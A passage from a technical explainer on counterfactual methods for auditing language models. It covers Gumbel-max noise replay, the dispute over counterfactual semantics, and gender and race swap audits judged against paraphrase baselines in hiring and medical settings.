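Over many draws, each token wins exactly as often as its probability requires. All the randomness is now in the $g$'s, so a researcher can store them and use them again. Suppose the noise is 0.2 for "yes" and 0.8 for "no":

| | Total for "yes" | Total for "no" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the gap | −0.51 + 0.2 = −0.31 | −0.92 + 0.8 = −0.12 | no |
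| Without the gap | −0.36 + 0.2 = −0.16 | −1.20 + 0.8 = −0.40 | yes |

With this noise, removing the gap changes the answer. If the noise for "no" had been 1.2, the answer would have been "no" both times. Removing the gap changes the answer in 10% of noise draws, always from "no" to "yes". Since the original CV gets a "no" 40% of the time, a quarter of the rejected applicants would have been invited without the gap, according to this method.

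No "yes" ever becomes a "no" in this example because Gumbel-max sampling has a property called *counterfactual stability*. If the model produced token $t$ under probabilities $p$, the same noise can produce a different token $t'$ under new probabilities $p'$ only if

$$\frac{p'_{t'}}{p_{t'}} > \frac{p'_t}{p_t}.$$

The original token had the higher total, so another token can replace it only by gaining more log-probability than it does. Other samplers lack this property. *Inverse transform sampling* lists the tokens in a fixed order and uses one random number to pick a place in the list. For example, the probabilities of tokens A, B and C might change from (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) to (0.1, 0.45, 0.45). With a random number of 0.6, the sampler picks B before the change and C after it, even though B and C gained equally. Listing the tokens in a different order could give a different result.

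Stability isn't guaranteed if the sampler first discards unlikely tokens, as top-k and top-p sampling do. In Chatzi and colleagues' experiments, shared noise still made the outputs more similar with both methods.

### Recovering the noise behind an existing text

Often nobody stored the noise. Ravfogel and colleagues showed how to draw noise values that could have produced a given text. For each position in the text:

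1. Draw a total for the token that actually appears there, from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log \sum_v \exp(\ell_v)$.
2. Draw a total for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit and cut off at the total from step 1, so that the observed token wins.
3. Subtract each token's logit from its total. The remainder is the noise.

Running the model on the edited prompt with this noise gives one counterfactual text. Many noise values could have produced the original text, so repeating the procedure can give different results. For an applicant who got a "no", a quarter of the repetitions would give a "yes".

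The procedure also works on human-written text. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) recover noise from student essays and replay it under a prompt for a different score, such as a higher one, on one criterion. A multiplier on the noise controls how closely the revision follows the original. This is useful for showing students a better version of their own work, but students don't write by sampling from the model, so the noise describes only how the model might have written the essay.

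### How similar the outputs are

Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a short story about Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island and ends up alone. They then renamed the captain Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. With new sampling noise, the story diverged after a few words. With the original noise, it followed the first version for longer but ended happily, with Maeve reunited with a lost love. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the last few words.

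They also took model responses to 2,000 questions and made two edited versions of each. For each version, they replaced one random token in the original response and regenerated the text after it. For both models they tested, the new text stayed closer to the original with shared Gumbel noise than with new noise. Inverse transform sampling with shared noise fell in between.

Shared noise removes differences caused by random sampling, but not those caused by the network's sensitivity to small changes in wording. One different token changes the input for every later step. An extra word also shifts the positions of later tokens, so they are sampled with different noise than in the original. Ravfogel and colleagues saw small differences accumulate in this way when they edited models instead of prompts. After an edit that made the model place the Louvre in Rome, continuations of unrelated Wikipedia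 sentences differed from the originals by 10–15% in edit distance.

### Sample sizes and rankings

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, used shared noise to compare different models on the same prompt. They call this *coupled* generation. If $R$ and $R'$ are the two models' scores,

$$\text{Var}_{\text{independent}}(R - R') = \text{Var}_{\text{coupled}}(R - R') + 2\,\text{Cov}_{\text{coupled}}(R, R').$$

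Coupling doesn't change the average difference, but it reduces the variance if the models tend to be right or wrong under the same noise. On computer science questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, coupling reduced the number of samples needed to compare Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to a given accuracy by 40%. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models and disappeared for very different ones. The same formula applies to one model under two prompts, so coupling should help most when an edit has little effect, though Corvelo Benz and colleagues did not test this.

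Coupling can change rankings based on win rates, the share of comparisons in which one model's answer beats another's. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two prompts, each with one preferred answer:

| Model | Chance of preferred answer (prompt 1, prompt 2) | Win rate, independent | Win rate, coupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40, 1.00 | 0.1545 | 0.0525 |
| 2 | 0.48, 0.90 | 0.1568 | 0.0225 |
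| 3 | 0.50, 0.89 | 0.1623 | 0.0300 |

Coupled draws rank the models in order of their average chance of giving the preferred answer, which is 0.70 for model 1, 0.69 for model 2 and 0.695 for model 3. Independent draws instead rank model 3 first.

The change was smaller in practice, when GPT-4o judged answers to 500 real user questions. Llama 3.1 8B tied for first place with its 8-bit compressed version when draws were independent, but came first alone when they were coupled. Coupled draws also produced more ties between individual answers.

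The noise should be shared only within a pair. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) used the same random seed, the number that determines the sampler's random draws, for every question in a pass over a benchmark. If the noise favoured the letter "B" for one question, it favoured "B" for the others too, so the model got groups of questions right or wrong together. Twelve runs with a separate seed for each answer showed no such pattern. An auditor who tests 500 CVs should use the same noise for the two versions of each CV and new noise for the next CV, because errors shared across CVs might not average out.

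### Beckers's objection

Beckers (2026) argues in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that Gumbel counterfactuals rest on a confused idea of what a language model is. Taken literally, a model runs on a deterministic computer that gets its random numbers from something like the clock. Its answer to another prompt would then depend on the details of that mechanism, and could change if we also supposed that it was Wednesday instead of Tuesday. The Gumbel method replaces this mechanism with a different sampler, chosen because it is stable, and assumes that the model is still the same.

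Beckers instead treats each token as truly random, with no hidden noise that settles the outcome in advance. In such a *nondeterministic causal model*, observing a run reveals only what happened to follow from the actual prompt. Every token depends on the whole prompt, so once the prompt is different, the original answer carries no information about what the new one would be:

$$P^*(y^* \mid x, y, x^*) = P(y^* \mid x^*)$$

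Here $x$ and $y$ are the actual prompt and answer, and $x^*$ and $y^*$ are the counterfactual ones. Generating a counterfactual only requires running the model on the new prompt, which is possible even with a closed commercial model. Beckers calls this the *simple semantics*. Under this semantics, a rejected applicant would have had a 70% chance of a "yes" without the gap, compared with 25% under the Gumbel method.

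The two views differ most sharply when an edit has no effect. If the probability of "yes" stays at 0.6, the Gumbel method never changes the answer, while the simple semantics gives the rejected applicant a 60% chance of a "yes". That chance comes entirely from sampling again, but someone asking whether the gap caused the rejection could easily mistake it for an effect of the gap.

Earlier work by Chatzi and colleagues and by Ravfogel and colleagues contains part of a reply to Beckers. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that if a sampler adds independent, identically distributed noise to each token's score and picks the highest, only Gumbel noise reproduces the softmax probabilities when there are more than two tokens. This setup comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 theory of human choice. They adopt it mainly because of precedent, and they accept that other stable samplers exist.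 Corvelo Benz and colleagues add that the default sampler in the software library PyTorch already implements Gumbel-max. The method therefore doesn't replace the sampler in models that use this default, but this doesn't explain why the noise should stay fixed when the prompt changes.

Beckers also offers a way to add stability to the simple semantics, by excluding the answers that stability forbids and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. The resulting counterfactuals may no longer average out to the interventional distribution, as Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) hold they should in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*. The Gumbel method meets this requirement in the CV example, since $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.7$, and so does the simple semantics. Under Beckers's stable version, every "yes" stays "yes" and a "no" becomes "yes" with probability 0.7, which gives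 $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.88$, although the model invites only 70% of applicants with the edited CV.

Coupling is still a way to save samples. An experimenter who runs both prompts with the same noise gets the correct average difference, whether or not each pair shows what the model would have written under the other prompt.

### Which questions need a counterfactual

The two distributions are enough to determine whether a model treats CVs with gaps worse on average, how much a retrieved document raises the probability of an answer, or which of two wordings more often leads to a refusal. They are also enough for part of Chatzi and colleagues' bias test, which had Llama 3 8B-Instruct invent census records for 114 people, then switched each person's sex and regenerated the rest of the record with the same noise. Men and women had the same median income in the original records, but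 most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when their sex was switched, and most women's stayed the same or rose. Regenerating the records with new noise could also have shown an average effect, but counting the people whose income changed requires the shared noise.

Questions about a particular output need a counterfactual. A rejected applicant may ask whether an employment gap caused the rejection, or the operator of an AI agent may ask whether a different instruction would have prevented a specific failure. For the second case, *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) records the agent's Gumbel noise and replays it with an edited instruction. The method also has to estimate the noise in the agent's environment, which is partly random too.

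Replaying tokens can give the wrong answer when the edit changes what they mean. In an example from Pona and colleagues, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual scene, the agent meets a lion, and option 2 is to confront the lion. Reusing the same noise favours option 2 again, even though the agent's original choice suggests caution. Pona and colleagues therefore carry over a description of the action, such as "cautious", instead of the token. The same problem would arise in an audit that reorders the options of a multiple-choice question.

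Without assuming a particular sampler, a researcher can still bound the chance that a rejected applicant would have been invited without the gap. Removing the gap raises the share of invitations from 60% to 70%, so at least 10% of all noise draws must turn a "no" into a "yes". At most 40% can, because only 40% of the original answers are "no". Dividing both limits by that 40% puts the chance between 25% and 100%. The Gumbel method gives 25%.

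## Experiments that swap words, judged against paraphrases

The simplest experiment on input text changes a name, a pronoun or a phrase, keeps the rest of the prompt the same, and compares the model's answers. A short program can make the edits. The one in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) swaps pairs such as "mother" and "father" or "she" and "he", all in one pass, so that "men and women" becomes "women and men". "Her" can correspond to "him" or "his", so the program uses the neighbouring words to pick the right one. When it swaps "black" and "white", it skips phrases like "Black Friday" and "white wine".

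Some texts have no plausible version with the words swapped. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) built 9,368 short patient descriptions from emergency-department records, added invented first names, and had five models rate how urgent each case was. They then changed the patients' genders and names and had the models rate the cases again. They made no second version of 22 descriptions, which involved conditions such as pregnancy and prostate trouble.

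If some answers change, the experimenter still needs to know how many would have changed after an edit unrelated to gender.

### A paraphrase changes almost as many answers

Yang and colleagues tried a gender swap on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. They kept 919 diagnosis questions in which the patient's gender shouldn't matter and swapped all the gendered words. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When Yang and colleagues instead had GPT-5.2 reword one sentence of each question without changing its meaning, the model changed 14.1% of its answers. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), so the experiment gives little evidence that the model is more sensitive to gender than to rewording.

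A 70-billion-parameter version changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.04), so the larger model does seem to react to gender and not only to rewording. But the difference is only 1.4 percentage points, about a fifth of the 7.4% measured after the gender swap.

The swap caused the changed answers, apart from those due to sampling noise. But it is a compound treatment that changes both the wording and the gender, and the paraphrases cast doubt on whether gender was the cause.

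The comparison is fair only if the paraphrase changes about as much of the text as the swap does. Yang and colleagues tested whether the size of a paraphrase matters by asking Llama 3.1 8B whether patients could manage at home. Paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of the answers, while paraphrases that changed 60% flipped 14%. The researchers therefore calculated the number of tokens each swap inserted, deleted or replaced as a share of the original's length, and asked GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changed the same share to within half a percentage point. GPT-5.2 got up to 50 attempts, with feedback on each. If none succeeded, the researchers kept the closest attempt that didn't exceed the target. In one 58-token message about arm pain, the gender swap changed a single token, and the matching paraphrase replaced "somewhat intense" with "fairly intense".

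Matching worked well for small edits. In one dataset, 98% of the paraphrases for gender edits were within the tolerance. For edits that rewrote more than a fifth of the tokens, only 22% were, and the rest fell short by 27 percentage points on average. A paraphrase that changes too little text exaggerates how much the targeted edit's effect differs from that of a paraphrase. This makes null results more convincing, but positive results for large rewrites less convincing.

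Yang and colleagues also used a cruder baseline that adds a fixed, irrelevant sentence before the prompt, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment." This baseline needs no second language model, but the added sentence doesn't match the swap in length.

### Measuring the difference between two outputs

The flip rate misses any change in confidence that leaves the answer the same. Other measures use the probabilities directly. If $P$ is the model's distribution over the possible answers for the original prompt and $Q$ its distribution for the edited one, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is

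$$\text{KL}(P \| Q) = \sum_k P(k) \log \frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}.$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. It also depends on which distribution comes first. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* removes this asymmetry by comparing both distributions with their average $M = \frac{1}{2}(P + Q)$:

$$\text{JSD}(P \| Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P \| M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(Q \| M).$$

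With logarithms to base 2, it lies between 0 and 1. For a yes/no question in which the model gives the likelier answer, the measures compare as follows:

| Probability of "yes" | Answer flips | KL | JSD | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 → 0.85 | no | 0.073 | 0.021 | −1.21 |
| 0.85 → 0.95 | no | 0.101 | 0.021 | +1.21 |
| 0.52 → 0.48 | yes | 0.005 | 0.001 | −0.16 |

The log-odds of "yes" are $\log(p/(1-p))$, and only this column shows the direction of an edit's effect. The one edit that flips the answer changes the probabilities far less than any other edit does.

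*Mutual information* measures how well the answers before the edit predict the answers after it, across the whole dataset. If $\hat p_{ab}$ is the share of texts with answer $a$ before and $b$ after, and $\hat p_{a\cdot}$ and $\hat p_{\cdot b}$ are the overall shares of each answer, then

$$\text{MI} = \sum_{a,b} \hat p_{ab} \log \frac{\hat p_{ab}}{\hat p_{a\cdot}\, \hat p_{\cdot b}}.$$

A high value means the answers stayed consistent, so the edit had little effect. Yang and colleagues also use $\phi$, the ordinary correlation between two yes/no variables, which can be negative if an edit tends to reverse the answers.

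To measure direction, they use a regression. Suppose an auditor swaps men's biographies to female and women's to male. Let $d_i$ be $+1$ when biography $i$ becomes female and $-1$ when it becomes male, and let $\Delta_i$ be the log-odds after the swap minus the log-odds under the baseline edit. The model is

$$\Delta_i = \beta\, d_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

and since $d_i^2$ is always 1, the least-squares estimate is just an average of signed changes:

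$$\hat\beta = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i \Delta_i.$$

If half of the swaps go in each direction, anything that raises every $\Delta_i$ by the same amount cancels out. For example, a paraphraser whose style makes everybody sound slightly more professional would not bias this estimate.

### Tests, and the advantage of probabilities

For KL and JSD, Yang and colleagues subtract each text's divergence after the paraphrase from its divergence after the swap, and check with a paired t-test whether the average difference is above zero. The flip rate, mutual information and $\phi$ give one number per dataset rather than one per text, so for these they use a *bootstrap*. They draw $N$ texts at random from the original $N$, with replacement, keep each text together with both of its edited versions, and recompute the difference between swap and paraphrase. They repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value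 for the flip rate is the share of repetitions in which the swap did not flip more answers than the paraphrase. For the regression, they test the sign of $\hat\beta$.

A measure based only on final answers can become useless when nearly all of them are the same. Llama 3.1 8B answered "yes" to 99 of 100 questions about whether a patient needed resources such as lab tests. An edit could lower the model's confidence in every answer without changing any of them.

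Yang and colleagues compared the power of the tests in a Monte Carlo simulation. They took the log-odds that Llama models produced for the original prompts and added random noise to imitate a paraphrase, or the same kind of noise plus some extra to imitate a swap. When the extra noise was zero, the tests' false positive rate averaged 4.3%, close to the intended 5%, and never exceeded 7.5%. For questions about whether to see a doctor, the tests using KL and JSD detected a moderate effect almost every time, while those using the flip rate, mutual information and $\phi$ detected it only about 5% of the time.

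Part of this gap arises because the simulation gave KL and JSD the exact probabilities but gave the other measures one random answer per prompt. This reasonably represents the choice an auditor faces when the probabilities are available. A bigger limitation is that the simulated effect averaged zero, pushing some texts towards "yes" and others towards "no". The simulation therefore shows that the tests can detect extra scatter, but not how well they detect a push in one direction.

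They also ran two checks on real models. As a positive control, they swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The flip rate was 87% for Llama 3.1 8B (84 percentage points above the paraphrase baseline) and 96% for the 70B model (96 points above). This test is easy, because almost any model that uses the prompt should pass it. As a negative control, they made the patient a year older and asked the same question. For the 8B model, four of the five measures were not significantly higher than for the paraphrase, and KL was borderline (p = 0.046).

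### Four bias audits with a baseline added

MedPerturb is a benchmark of 100 patient descriptions, some from Reddit and some written by GPT-4. Its creators had concluded that changes to gender and writing style affect language models more than they affect clinicians. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, using four edits: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colourful language such as "really" and exclamations. They compared each edit with matched paraphrases on three yes/no questions and five measures, for a total of 120 tests across the two models. Only 5 were significant after correction for multiple testing. All 5 involved colourful language in the smaller model, where it flipped answers about managing at home 17 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. Colourful language was one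 of the edits that were hard to match in length, although half of its paraphrases reached at least 97% of the target.

No gender edit changed the output detectably more than the paraphrases did. But when Yang and colleagues compared the edits with repeated runs of the *unchanged* prompt, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model exceeded the sampling noise. Only 2 of those 14 had also exceeded the paraphrases. The 14 include the gender swap on two of the three questions for the 70B model, so the swap did change what that model said. The two comparisons use different statistics, which may explain some of the drop from 14 to 2. The comparison with repeated runs uses ten sampled answers per prompt, while the comparison with paraphrases uses next-token probabilities for KL and JSD, and a majority vote over three answers for the other three measures.

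**Q-Pain** contains 50 descriptions of patients in pain, with blanks for race, gender and name. An earlier study had found that GPT-2 Large, now a very old model, was more likely to deny Asian men treatment. Yang and colleagues filled in the blanks for eight groups and compared the average probability of denial for all 28 pairs of groups. They found 5 significant differences, 3 of them with higher denial rates for Asian men. But paraphrasing also shifted the average significantly in 18 of 28 tests, including the tests for 4 of the 5 pairs that had differed.

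This is weaker evidence against racial bias than it may seem, because each test compares an effect with zero. The swap and the paraphrase could both have an effect without the effects being equally large or even in the same direction. The regression compares them directly, and it gives little evidence of bias. Only one of its 12 estimates (three models, two racial comparisons and two baselines) was significant. It was for GPT-2 Large on Asian and White patients, where the shift was −0.087 log-odds against the fixed sentence but −0.004 against the paraphrase.

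**DiscrimEval** contains 70 scenarios that each require a yes/no decision about a person. Yang and colleagues used a white, 60-year-old man as the reference and changed his gender, race or age in 14 ways. With Llama 3.1 70B, describing him as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, and describing him as 100 years old lowered them by 0.72. But none of the 14 changes had an effect significantly different from that of a paraphrase, on any measure or for either model.

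But all five measures ignore direction. Each of the six changes of gender or race raised the average log-odds of "yes" in both models, by 0.15 to 0.25 in the smaller one and by 0.33 to 1.00 in the larger. These results aren't independent, since all six changes use the same reference. If paraphrases raise the log-odds about as often as they lower them, their average shift is close to zero, and an average of 1.00 might stand out. Yang and colleagues don't report the average shift for the paraphrases. They argue that their regression fits DiscrimEval less well, because each change compares a category with one fixed reference profile. A paired test on the signed shifts would still be possible, and until someone runs it, we can't tell from "0 of 14" whether these models favour any group.

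**Bias in Bios** is a collection of professional biographies. Yang and colleagues used 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, balanced by gender, and asked two Qwen3 models which profession each person had. Swapping a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models, measured against either baseline. A shift of that size would lower a 50% probability of "professor" to about 38%.

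Hardly any biographies were that close, because the log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20. The swap therefore flipped only 0.7 percentage points more of Qwen3-32B's answers than the paraphrase did. On a second set of 1,724 biographies, the regression still found a shift of −0.55 for Qwen3-8B, with an extremely small p-value, but the excess flip rate was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.09), so an auditor who only counted flips would have called that model unbiased.

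### Fifteen flips in one direction

Suppose a model invites 50 of 100 applicants. After a swap from male to female names, 15 rejections become invitations and no invitation becomes a rejection. After a paraphrase, 8 rejections become invitations and 7 invitations become rejections. Both edits change 15% of the decisions, so a test that compares these flip rates detects no effect of gender. But the swap raises the number of invitations from 50 to 65, while the paraphrase raises it only to 51. If flips were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all 15 going in the same direction would be 1 in 16,384.

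Mutual information and $\phi$ do even worse here, because both suggest that the swap had a smaller effect than the paraphrase. $\phi$ is 0.73 for the swap and 0.70 for the paraphrase.

With log-odds, too, ignoring the direction of the shifts makes an effect much harder to detect. Suppose that rewording moves a model's log-odds up or down at random with a standard deviation of 1, and that a gender swap does the same but also adds 0.3 in favour of women. An auditor who compares the signed shifts needs about 90 texts for the difference to reach two standard errors, which is more than the 70 scenarios in DiscrimEval. An auditor who compares the squared shifts, which is roughly what an unsigned measure does, needs about 2,150.

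Real audits contain similar cases. *EQUITRIAGE* reports both the flip rate and a ratio that counts how often the woman got the less urgent rating for each time the man did. In another condition, Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender and made the pronouns neutral. The two versions of each description should then be identical, so any remaining flips are probably noise:

| Model | Flip rate, gender swapped | Ratio | Flip rate, identity removed | Ratio |
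|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% | 1.00 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% | 1.22 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% | 0.99 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% | 0.93 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% | 0.99 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 matches the invented case almost exactly. Its flip rate is the same whether or not the descriptions mention gender, even though Young and Matthews ran it at a temperature of zero. But when gender is included, more than two-thirds of the flips give the woman the less urgent rating, so about 4 more women than men per 100 pairs are rated less urgent. Nemotron-3-Super flips far more often, but its flips are much less lopsided, and they more often give the man the less urgent rating.

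The ratio isn't perfectly reliable either. When Young and Matthews removed only the name and gender, DeepSeek's ratio was 1.25. They suspect age is responsible, which is puzzling because both versions of a description give the same age.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers to the two candidates in 5.8% of pairs. It invited only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers more often, in 7.4% of pairs, but split them 871 to 904. The study tests such splits with *McNemar's test*, which uses only the pairs with different answers. If $b$ pairs go one way and $c$ the other,

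$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b - c| - 1)^2}{b + c}.$$

The result is overwhelming for GPT-3.5-turbo and nowhere near significant for GPT-5.4-mini.

### Choosing between signed and unsigned comparisons

The average signed effect shows whether a model favours one group. Zero is a natural standard for it only if the effects of harmless edits also average out to zero, and the Q-Pain paraphrases show that they sometimes don't. An auditor can correct for this by subtracting the average shift caused by paraphrases or, as in Bias in Bios, by swapping in both directions.

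Experiments should also report the size of the change. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) changes one detail of a simulated survey respondent, such as gender or education, and gives each change in the answers a plus or minus sign according to the direction of the swap. Dividing the average change by its spread across respondents gives a widely used effect size, but this can be large even for a trivial effect if every respondent's answers change by almost the same tiny amount. The paper therefore also divides the average change by how much real people's answers vary.

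An unsigned comparison with paraphrases is the right standard when the direction of a change has no meaning or doesn't matter to the question. Adding colourful language, for example, has no obvious opposite. A model might also rate chest pain as more urgent in men and abdominal pain as more urgent in women, so that the average effect of gender is zero even though gender matters in every case. And sometimes the auditor wants to know how stable the answers are for individuals, who can be harmed by a flip in either direction. A flip rate or a JSD can't be negative, and almost any edit makes it positive, so the auditor has to compare it with the value for other harmless edits to tell whether changing gender affects the output more than they do.

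Yang and colleagues point out that even a slight paraphrase of a medical text can alter the emphasis, make the patient seem less reliable or suggest a different diagnosis. Paraphrases that change the meaning raise the baseline, so a real effect of gender has to be larger to be detected. For this reason, and because their medical datasets are small, they read a null result as "indistinguishable from paraphrasing" and not as proof of no effect. KL and JSD also need next-token probabilities, which aren't available for some commercial models.

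### From bare prompts to realistic ones

A fair comparison can still mislead if the prompt is unlike the ones people use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models screen real IT résumés under names that suggested different races and genders. All the prompts included instructions not to discriminate. With a bare prompt, four open models showed racial gaps in interview rates of about 2 percentage points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name and location, and text about its culture from its public careers page. With Meta as the company, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

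Asking these commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (This test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everyone.) Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

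Karvonen and Marks did not use a paraphrase baseline. Their measure is signed, though, and random sensitivity to wording wouldn't favour the same groups in every model. They also used a separate synthetic dataset to identify directions in the open models' internal activity that correspond to race and gender, and neutralized those directions while the models read the résumés. This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points, which makes it hard to attribute them to incidental features of the names.

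It is less clear whether the added context creates a preference or only exposes one. An interview rate can change only if some candidates are near the cutoff. If a bare prompt makes a model accept almost everyone, a moderate preference would barely show, just as a shift of 0.5 log-odds barely changed the answers in Bias in Bios. Asking for only the top 10% could bring more candidates near the cutoff. Comparing probabilities in both settings would help distinguish these explanations, but Karvonen and Marks report interview rates.

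Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, reused these résumés with seven models, all of which reasoned before answering. A language model proposed concepts that might affect the answers and edited the résumés to add or remove them. The gender effects detected in five models all favoured women, and the racial effects detected in five models all favoured Black candidates, by about 3 to 5 percentage points. The edits may also have changed other things. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed concepts for problems like this, but some faulty edits probably passed.

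*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tests newer models with a short prompt that gives the job title, firm and location. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White candidates by 2.1 percentage points. The 13 later models favoured Black candidates by up to 3.0 points or showed no significant gap. GLM-5.1, released in April 2026, favoured Black candidates by 1.6 points. Karvonen and Marks's realistic prompts also produced gaps in favour of Black candidates, but most of the gaps in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* are much smaller.

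Other audits find effects in the opposite direction. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, removed names and added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of different groups in Singapore. Across 18 models, the results favoured the markers of Chinese and Caucasian men. The markers were not job requirements, but a model might still treat membership of a robotics club as a sign of technical skill, in which case the comparison measures the effect of perceived skill as well as that of ethnicity and gender.

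The same problem can arise in a gender swap. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, most of them older, to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 1.0% to 2.8%, whether the prompt described an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. But besides names and pronouns, the versions differed in wording, with words such as "empathetic" in the women's résumés and "decisive" in the men's.

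To separate the effect of the descriptions from that of the names and pronouns, Keita and colleagues took 300 résumés, combined each set of descriptions with each set of names and pronouns, and tested the four models that were still available. The male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, whichever name the résumé carried. With the descriptions held fixed, a male name and pronouns raised the estimate for three of the four models in the role of an ordinary recruiter, but for only one in the role of a senior expert. In those four cases, the name and pronouns accounted for between 32% and 59% of the original gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

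## Experiments that have a language model rewrite the text

In one film review used by Reber and colleagues, the "biggest disappointment" was waiting until the end for the acting instructors to break in and apologize. Swapping "disappointment" for "surprise" would leave the review just as insulting. In GPT-4o's positive version, which changes nearly every clause, the "most delightful surprise" was how the instructors had crafted such unique performances.

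Tone, helpfulness and complexity often run through a whole text, so researchers who study them usually have a language model produce a *rewrite*, a version with one concept changed and, ideally, nothing else. Reber and colleagues rewrote 25,000 film reviews twice for only about $60.

The rewrite instruction partly defines the concept being studied. "More helpful" and "more helpful, with additional relevant information" specify different changes to a text, so experiments that use them measure the effects of different treatments. Reber and colleagues recommend reading samples and revising the instruction until the rewrites look right. When a text was phrased as a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, so they told it not to. Some texts also had no tone to reverse. A neutral question about folding clothes, rewritten to be positive and then rewritten again to be negative,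 mentioned clothes that were "annoyingly the same size".

### Instructions built from a causal graph

An instruction to change nothing else asks for a direct effect, because it holds the mediators fixed along with everything else. Gat and colleagues instead derive the instruction from a causal graph:

1. Name the concept and its new value.
2. List the confounders and tell the model to hold them fixed.
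3. For a total effect, leave the mediators free and, optionally, tell the model that the change may affect them. For a direct effect, add them to the list of things to hold fixed.

They tried this with GPT-4 on the patient's message about a severe cough, in which the sore throat is a mediator. Both direct-effect rewrites they show changed only the description of the cough. The prompt for the total effect mentioned that a cough could affect the sore throat. One of the resulting rewrites kept an uncomfortable sore throat, while the other reduced it to a slight soreness.

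Both versions are plausible, since a patient with a mild cough might or might not have a sore throat, so Gat and colleagues generate several rewrites and average the effects. But the average is right only if the rewriter includes the sore throat as often as it would really occur. Suppose a diagnostic model gives a disease a probability of 0.7 for the original message, 0.5 for a mild cough with a sore throat, and 0.2 for a mild cough alone. If 30% of such patients would still have a sore throat, the total effect of the milder cough is $0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.2 - 0.7 = -0.41$. If 80% of the rewrites keep the sore throat, the estimate is −0.26, however many rewrites we generate. They suggest reweighting the rewrites to correct this, which requires knowing the true share of such patients who would still have a sore throat.

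The rewriter can also change something it should hold fixed. To change only the service in "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", a rewrite should make the waiter friendly and keep the praise for the lobster and decor. When Gat and colleagues prepared training data for another method, they used small classifiers to discard rewrites that altered the wrong concept. A filter like this can only check concepts that someone has listed, so it can miss other changes the rewriter may make, such as fixing spelling, adding politeness or tidying the formatting.

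### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues correct for such habits without listing them. Their method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), measures how an attribute of a response affects the score from a reward model, though the same procedure works for any numerical output $f(x)$. Let $R(y)$ be the score of a response $y$ to a given prompt, and let $W$ be 1 if the response has the attribute and 0 otherwise. The *naive* estimator compares the responses as they are:

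$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}} = \text{mean of } R(y) \text{ where } W=1 \;-\; \text{mean of } R(y) \text{ where } W=0$$

This has the same problem as comparing CVs with and without career gaps, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

Let $\text{Re}(y, w)$ be a rewrite of $y$ that sets the attribute to $w$. The *single-rewrite* estimator compares each response with its own rewrite:

$$\tilde\delta = \begin{cases} R(y) - R(\text{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } W=1 \\ R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(y) & \text{if } W=0 \end{cases}$$

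This removes differences between the groups, but it compares a text that GPT-4o has rewritten with one that it hasn't. RATE replaces the original with a second rewrite that restores the attribute to its original value:

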